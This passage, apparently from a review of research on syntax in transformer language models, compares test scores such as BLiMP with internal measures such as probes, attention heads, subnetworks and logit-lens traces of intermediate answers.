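Zhao and colleagues designed a transformer that carries out the inside-outside algorithm. It processes one span length per layer, from short to long and then back, so it needs about twice as many layers as the sentence has words. Each layer also needs an attention head for every symbol in the grammar. For a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, with 1,600 symbols and sentences of 25 words, the transformer needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and hidden states of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads per layer to 15 by keeping only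 the most common symbols and compressing the results, and the bracketing score on newspaper sentences fell only from 78.8 to 71.3. BERT could therefore plausibly approximate the algorithm, though the number of layers needed still grows with sentence length.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that d transformer layers followed by 5d + 7 simpler layers are enough for a grammar of depth d. The number of layers therefore depends on the depth of the grammar rather than the length of the sentence. This can mean far fewer layers, because the length of the longest sentence may grow exponentially with depth.

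However, the proof relies on attention set by hand and needs a separate head in every layer for each possible tree shape. It also requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same length, which is not true of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars or Parley's. The theorem guarantees only that the model gives almost no probability to words that can't come next, so a model that always chose the same one of several permissible words would satisfy it. The inside-outside algorithm, by contrast, gives each word its correct probability.

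*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives a more general proof for transformers that run their layers repeatedly and have extra blank positions to work in. It notes that this kind of result doesn't by itself explain what transformers do in practice. Nandakumar and colleagues likewise leave open whether training would produce their construction.

Failing to learn a task in training also doesn't show that a network lacks the capacity for it. Parley's three-layer transformers never reached the final stage, even after about 10 million training steps, but that doesn't prove three layers are too few. The networks that failed at inorder listings were also very small, with two encoder and two decoder layers.

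### From artificial languages to English

Results on artificial grammars show that training a transformer to predict symbols can be enough for it to encode deep trees. They don't show that a model trained on English does the same, partly because English gives it less need to. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank produces short sentences with little local ambiguity, and that a transformer with about 100,000 weights can learn it well. A large language model may therefore predict English syntax accurately without the thorough parsing that harder grammars require.

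Zhao and colleagues trained both a model and a linear probe on artificial sentences, then extracted trees for real newspaper sentences. The bracketing score was 64.3, compared with less than 41 when the probe used word vectors without context. Word meanings can't explain the difference, since neither the model nor the probe had seen meaningful text. The link to ordinary language models is only partial, because a model trained on meaningful text can also use word meanings and may rely less on structure.

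Real text also contains mistakes. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced about 15% of the digits at the start of a string with random ones, networks trained on clean strings produced a valid continuation about 30% of the time. Adding errors to a tenth of the training strings raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error. The low score doesn't rule out parsing, because a parser that applied the grammar strictly would also have trouble with such strings. But it suggests that training on ordinary text favours something looser than exact parsing.

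The warnings about method apply to natural language more readily than the successes do. If attention patterns can mislead when the correct procedure is known, they are no more trustworthy for English, where nobody can check them against one. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' recursion head, whose name fitted its attention pattern but not the procedure.

These grammars also leave out meaning. The inside pass computes what kind of constituent a span could be, so for "loves Mary" it would compute the label "verb phrase". A network could assign every such label correctly without working out what the phrases mean.

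## Test scores and internal measures compared in the same models

If behavioural tests and intrinsic measures both detect hierarchical computation, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Several studies have checked this by taking both measurements on the same models.

### Syntax probes and BLiMP

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether the models whose hidden states reveal the most syntax also do best on grammar tests. They trained three kinds of probe on each of 32 models with publicly downloadable weights and up to 8 billion parameters. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that can only rotate and rescale the hidden states. The third, the head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it also gives the direction of each link.

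The probes learned from newspaper sentences in the Penn Treebank. Agarwal and colleagues then applied them to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair and fitted a straight line with one data point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of links the probe got right) + error

If the probes showed how much syntax a model can use, β₁ would be clearly positive and the line would explain much of the variation in accuracy.

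| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotate-and-rescale variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² corrects for the variance a useless predictor would explain by chance, so it can be negative. With the structural probe, a ten-point increase in correct links was associated with an increase of only 1.3 points on BLiMP, which is small enough to be due to chance.

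Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each area of grammar. Only pronoun agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", had a significant relationship with any of the syntax probes. Subject-verb agreement and question words with their gaps did not, although one would expect the tree to matter most there. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, which has nothing to do with syntax. This probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so they suspect the pronoun result is also a coincidence.

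The structural probe was checked on four sets of difficult pairs to see whether it had found the one link that mattered most, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the sets, the probe's result and the model's test result agreed (both right or both wrong) only 40–60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated results would agree about that often when a model passes about half the pairs. On easy pairs, agreement can be high even if the two results are unrelated. If the probe and the model are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

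Comparing sentences within each model avoids this problem. In just 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets, at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they passed than for the pairs they failed.

### Two readings of the mismatch

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "external targeted evaluations remain the gold standard" for assessing a model's syntactic knowledge. Two of the four authors, Murty and Manning, had criticised behavioural tests in their earlier paper on tree projections.

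But the mismatch between the two measures is equally consistent with these probes being a poor intrinsic measure. They detect short links much more easily than long ones, and a model can encode a tree without using it. BLiMP is an imperfect standard too, because the first-noun rule solves all its subject-verb pairs.

The data are also consistent with a weak relationship. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. Many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 32 unrelated models would. The study is good evidence against a strong relationship between linear syntax probes and BLiMP scores, but it doesn't cover tree projections or interventions.

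### Probes for grammaticality

Agreement is much closer when the probe looks for the same property as the test. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, asked whether hidden states separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They averaged the hidden states at the final punctuation mark for each group and took the difference between the two averages:

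θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe subtracts the overall average from each sentence's hidden state and labels the sentence grammatical if θ · h is above zero, where h is the centred state. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn the task by itself. Li and Kim fitted it to LI-Adger, the dataset of sentences written by linguists, and tested it on BLiMP in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights.

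The probe's accuracy is how often it gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher score, and the model's accuracy is how often it gave that sentence the higher probability. In small models the probe was less accurate than the model, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In large models it was as accurate or more accurate, by up to 6.9 points. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes for grammaticality beat probability scores on BLiMP.

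To check whether the probe was only detecting the probability the model assigned to each sentence, Li and Kim refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so probability can't explain most of its success.

These results make it less likely that probes in general are unrelated to test scores. They are not direct evidence about hierarchical computation, though, because a model could detect that a sentence is ungrammatical with any rule that works, including one based on word order.

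### The wider literature

Graichen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared groups of studies. Of the 147 probing studies they assessed, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between areas of grammar. On BLiMP, however, the median transformer scored above 85% on every kind of agreement but much lower on areas that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers. Results from other tests, covering 113 languages, also varied with the area of grammar.

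Graichen and colleagues take this as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how well models represent or use syntax. However, the comparison is coarser than Agarwal and colleagues' because it classifies each probing study as a success, a failure or mixed, while test scores are percentages. A probe that recovers 70% of links and one that recovers 95% may both count as successes, which would hide real differences between areas of grammar. Researchers also publish positive results more readily than negative ones, as the review acknowledges.

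Only 19% of the studies used interventions. Most of the literature therefore can't show whether models use the syntax that probes find in them.

### Hierarchical rules that appear late in training

Measurements during training can show whether internal structure and test scores change together. In a 2023 study, Murty and colleagues trained transformers on nested brackets and on McCoy and colleagues' question and tense tasks, where the training data fit two rules. They used five depths, from 2 to 10 layers, with ten runs at each depth.

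The networks' in-domain accuracy levelled off early, but they kept improving on the hierarchical rule long afterwards. If training had stopped at that point, average accuracy on new sentence types would have been below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With longer training it reached about 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Earlier researchers stopped training too soon, which is partly why they concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests.

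Networks of medium depth were the most likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would identify the best depth from training sentences alone, so that no test on new sentence types would be needed. The tree score was highest at the best depth on both tasks, while the size of the weights and how narrowly attention was focused did not identify it. But they compared only three depths per task, so a random ranking would put the best depth first on both tasks one time in nine.

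The tree projections themselves were less informative, because at every depth they came close to the gold trees, even in networks that never learned the hierarchical rule. The successful networks differed in how closely their computation followed a tree, not in how well that tree matched the gold one. This may help explain Agarwal and colleagues' result, since their probes also measure how well a model's trees match the gold trees.

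*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes another internal measure of how well a model's representations preserve compositional structure.

### Attention heads that predict a rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made this kind of prediction for many more networks. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes the second pair before opening it.

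All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of string, but they applied different rules to new kinds. To predict which rule a network would apply, Li and colleagues examined its attention on the familiar strings. Some attention heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened, as at the third symbol of "())(". Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. One-layer networks never had such a head and never learned the rule. Similarly, in 79 transformers trained on the question task, having a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted use of the hierarchical rule.

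They then removed these attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in networks whose heads had focused on the faulty positions in the new strings, and rose in networks whose heads had focused on the other positions. The second kind of head therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though its presence was good evidence that a network would follow the rule. In the question task, removing the patterns made almost no difference.

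An internal pattern can therefore predict behaviour without producing it. The experiment also shows that removal studies can underestimate how much attention heads matter if they test only familiar strings. Making attention uniform in these heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones.

### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) changed an internal pattern in BERT during training and measured the effect on BLiMP. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in links of the dependency tree, such as the link from a verb to its object. During normal training, this specialisation emerged abruptly, and BLiMP scores began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

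This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the heads, but both could have had another cause. They therefore added a term to the training loss:

loss = (loss on masked words) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers pairs of words linked in the tree, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ suppresses attention along the tree's links, while a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages of three runs after 100,000 training steps.

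| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 67 |
| Encouraged | 2.39 | 74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 |

Suppression lowered BERT's BLiMP score and made it worse at predicting words in general. Encouraging syntactic attention made prediction even worse but didn't lower the BLiMP score, so the drop under suppression seems to come at least partly from losing the attention pattern. Even without that pattern, BERT scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so it must have had other ways to judge many of the pairs.

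Encouraging syntactic attention didn't improve scores on BLiMP. Among normally trained models that differed only in their random starting points, the amount of syntactic attention wasn't correlated with ability either. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. If every normally trained model has enough, comparing them will show no relationship even though syntactic attention matters. The same could be true of the syntax in Agarwal and colleagues' 32 models, so the lack of a correlation there doesn't show that those models don't use it.

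### Two rules in one network

A single network can also contain parts that follow different rules, as *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found in transformers trained on the question task.

They first showed that the training objective affects hierarchical generalization. Transformers trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question followed the hierarchical rule about 75% of the time on average, while those trained only to produce the question from the statement did much worse. A GRU trained to predict every word also learned the hierarchical rule for questions. McCoy and colleagues had trained their recurrent networks only to produce the output, so their results are weaker evidence that hierarchical generalization requires a tree in the architecture.

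Ahuja and colleagues then searched one transformer for subnetworks by switching off some of its 48 attention heads without changing the weights. After 15,000 training steps, the whole network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the new questions, while one subnetwork followed it on all of them. Another subnetwork followed it on none but still got every familiar question right, as a network that always moved the first auxiliary would.

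The search for the hierarchical subset used 100 of the new questions, so it might have created the rule by selecting heads that happened to give the right answers. This is unlikely, because the search failed in two controls: untrained networks, and networks whose training data included examples that fit only the first-auxiliary rule. When Ahuja and colleagues instead added examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the training data, they tried 128 search settings and found no subset that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

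The hierarchical subset appeared after about 9,000 steps, when the whole network followed the hierarchical rule on only 5% of new questions. The first-auxiliary subset remained at the end of training, when the whole network mostly followed that rule. A network can therefore contain a hierarchical mechanism despite a low test score, or a shortcut despite a high one.

In such a network, a test and an internal search can give different answers that are both right, because the test shows which rule has more influence on the output and the search shows which rules the network could apply. But not every network is a mixture of this kind. In transformers with one head per layer, Ahuja and colleagues couldn't reliably find either subset, although these networks generalised slightly better than those with four heads per layer.

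### Two-step questions

Large language models can't easily be retrained for experiments like these, but researchers can look for intermediate answers in them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used questions that take two steps. To get from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to 1971, for example, one can first identify the author, John Boyne, and then recall his birth year. The answer for a book x is g(f(x)), where f gives the book's author and g gives an author's birth year. The intermediate answer f(x) plays the same role as the value of the inner bracket in a sum.

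Each model received ten solved examples and then a new question, across 18 kinds of task. Models often failed to combine two steps they could do separately, a failure known as the compositionality gap. For Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% of the questions where it could do both steps separately, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, though all these models are now out of date.

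To see how a model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. A language model turns its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a ranking of tokens at each layer. The strength of an intermediate answer is its reciprocal rank, or one divided by its position in the ranking. If "John" comes second at some layer, the value there is 0.5. They used the highest value at any layer to measure how compositional the process was.

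When the 3-billion-parameter Llama had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the intermediate answer was clearly visible inside the model. For example, it went through "authentic" to get from "bogus" to "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name left almost no trace, even when the model answered correctly. On most individual questions, the trace of the intermediate answer was either strong or nearly absent, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

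Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, the strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and with so few tasks the relationship could be due to chance. In four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The intermediate answer was also often visible when the final answer was wrong. Test scores were therefore a poor guide to which kind of process a model had used.

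### The link to embedding geometry

The arrangement of the model's word vectors was a much better guide. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether one fixed vector t could take every input in a task to its answer:

(input vector of x) + t ≈ (output vector of the answer)

Suppose two films have input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct years have output vectors (3, 2) and (2, 3). Adding t = (2, 2) to either input gives the correct output, so a model could get the year this way without identifying the director. The researchers estimated t from 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest.

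The better this worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer tended to be (r² = 0.65), and the relationship was about as strong in the other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training leaves some two-step relations so well represented that a model can treat them as one step, and that it composes the steps when it can't. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a few tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test whether changing the geometry would change the process.

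### Why a missing trace doesn't prove absence

The logit lens detects an intermediate answer only if the model stores it in the same form as its final outputs. The film director's identity might be present in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with another decoding method and found broadly similar traces, but the relationship with geometry was much weaker (r² = 0.30). How compositional a task appears therefore depends partly on the decoding method.

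A visible trace of the intermediate answer doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also swapped hidden states between tasks with the same first step. They took the state in which the intermediate answer was clearest while the model was finding the German opposite of one word. They then inserted that state while the model was finding the Spanish opposite of another word. If the state carried only the first word's opposite, the model should translate that opposite into Spanish.

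The swap raised that answer by 0.20 on the paper's measure, but it also raised the German answer by 0.24 and lowered the original answer by 0.95. The inserted state therefore had some of the expected effect, but it also carried some information about the German task and disrupted the old answer more than it produced the new one. On another pair of tasks, about companies and their products, swaps had larger effects on questions with a clear trace than on those without one. This supports the distinction between the two processes but does not show that the model answers every question without a trace by a direct route.

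Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test whether the compositional process generalises better, but they expect it to, since a model that has memorised the step from film to year can't use that step for a new film.

### Adjectives and nouns

Dhar and colleagues found that language models don't reliably express the compositional information in their hidden states. They also tested whether models can recognise that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't. The hidden states again did better than chance, while the models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%. Larger models weren't always better. On the task about sentences such as "The runner set a new record", a larger version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 12.6 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for the smaller one.

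But three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on that task, which suggests that each model gave the same answer to every question. If so, a high score on the task isn't evidence of composition, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to compose.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) likewise notes that compositional representations don't necessarily lead to compositional behaviour. McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an older model that stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary, to illustrate how this could happen. Training can arrange the vectors in a regular way, although nothing in the model's design makes related words have related vectors. This regularity doesn't help with a word outside the vocabulary, because the model has no procedure for building a new vector. McCoy and colleagues leave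 open whether the same explanation applies to transformers.

### Results side by side

The table covers the main studies that took both kinds of measurement on the same models.

| Study | Behavioural measure | Internal measure | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | BLiMP | Trees from three kinds of probe | No clear relationship |
| Li and Kim | BLiMP | Probe for grammaticality | Largely, though the probe did worse in small models |
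| Murty and colleagues, 2023 | Hierarchical rule on new sentences | Tree score and match with gold trees | The tree score did; the match with gold trees didn't |
| Li and colleagues | Nesting rule on new bracket strings | Attention to faulty or sound positions | Yes, but removing some of the heads improved accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | BLiMP | Attention along tree links | Suppression lowered scores; encouragement didn't raise them |
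| Ahuja and colleagues | Hierarchical rule on new questions | Subsets of attention heads | Partly, since one network contained both rules |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | Accuracy on two-step questions | Trace of the intermediate answer | Weakly (r² = 0.22) |
| Dhar and colleagues | Three adjective-noun tasks | Information in hidden states | No |
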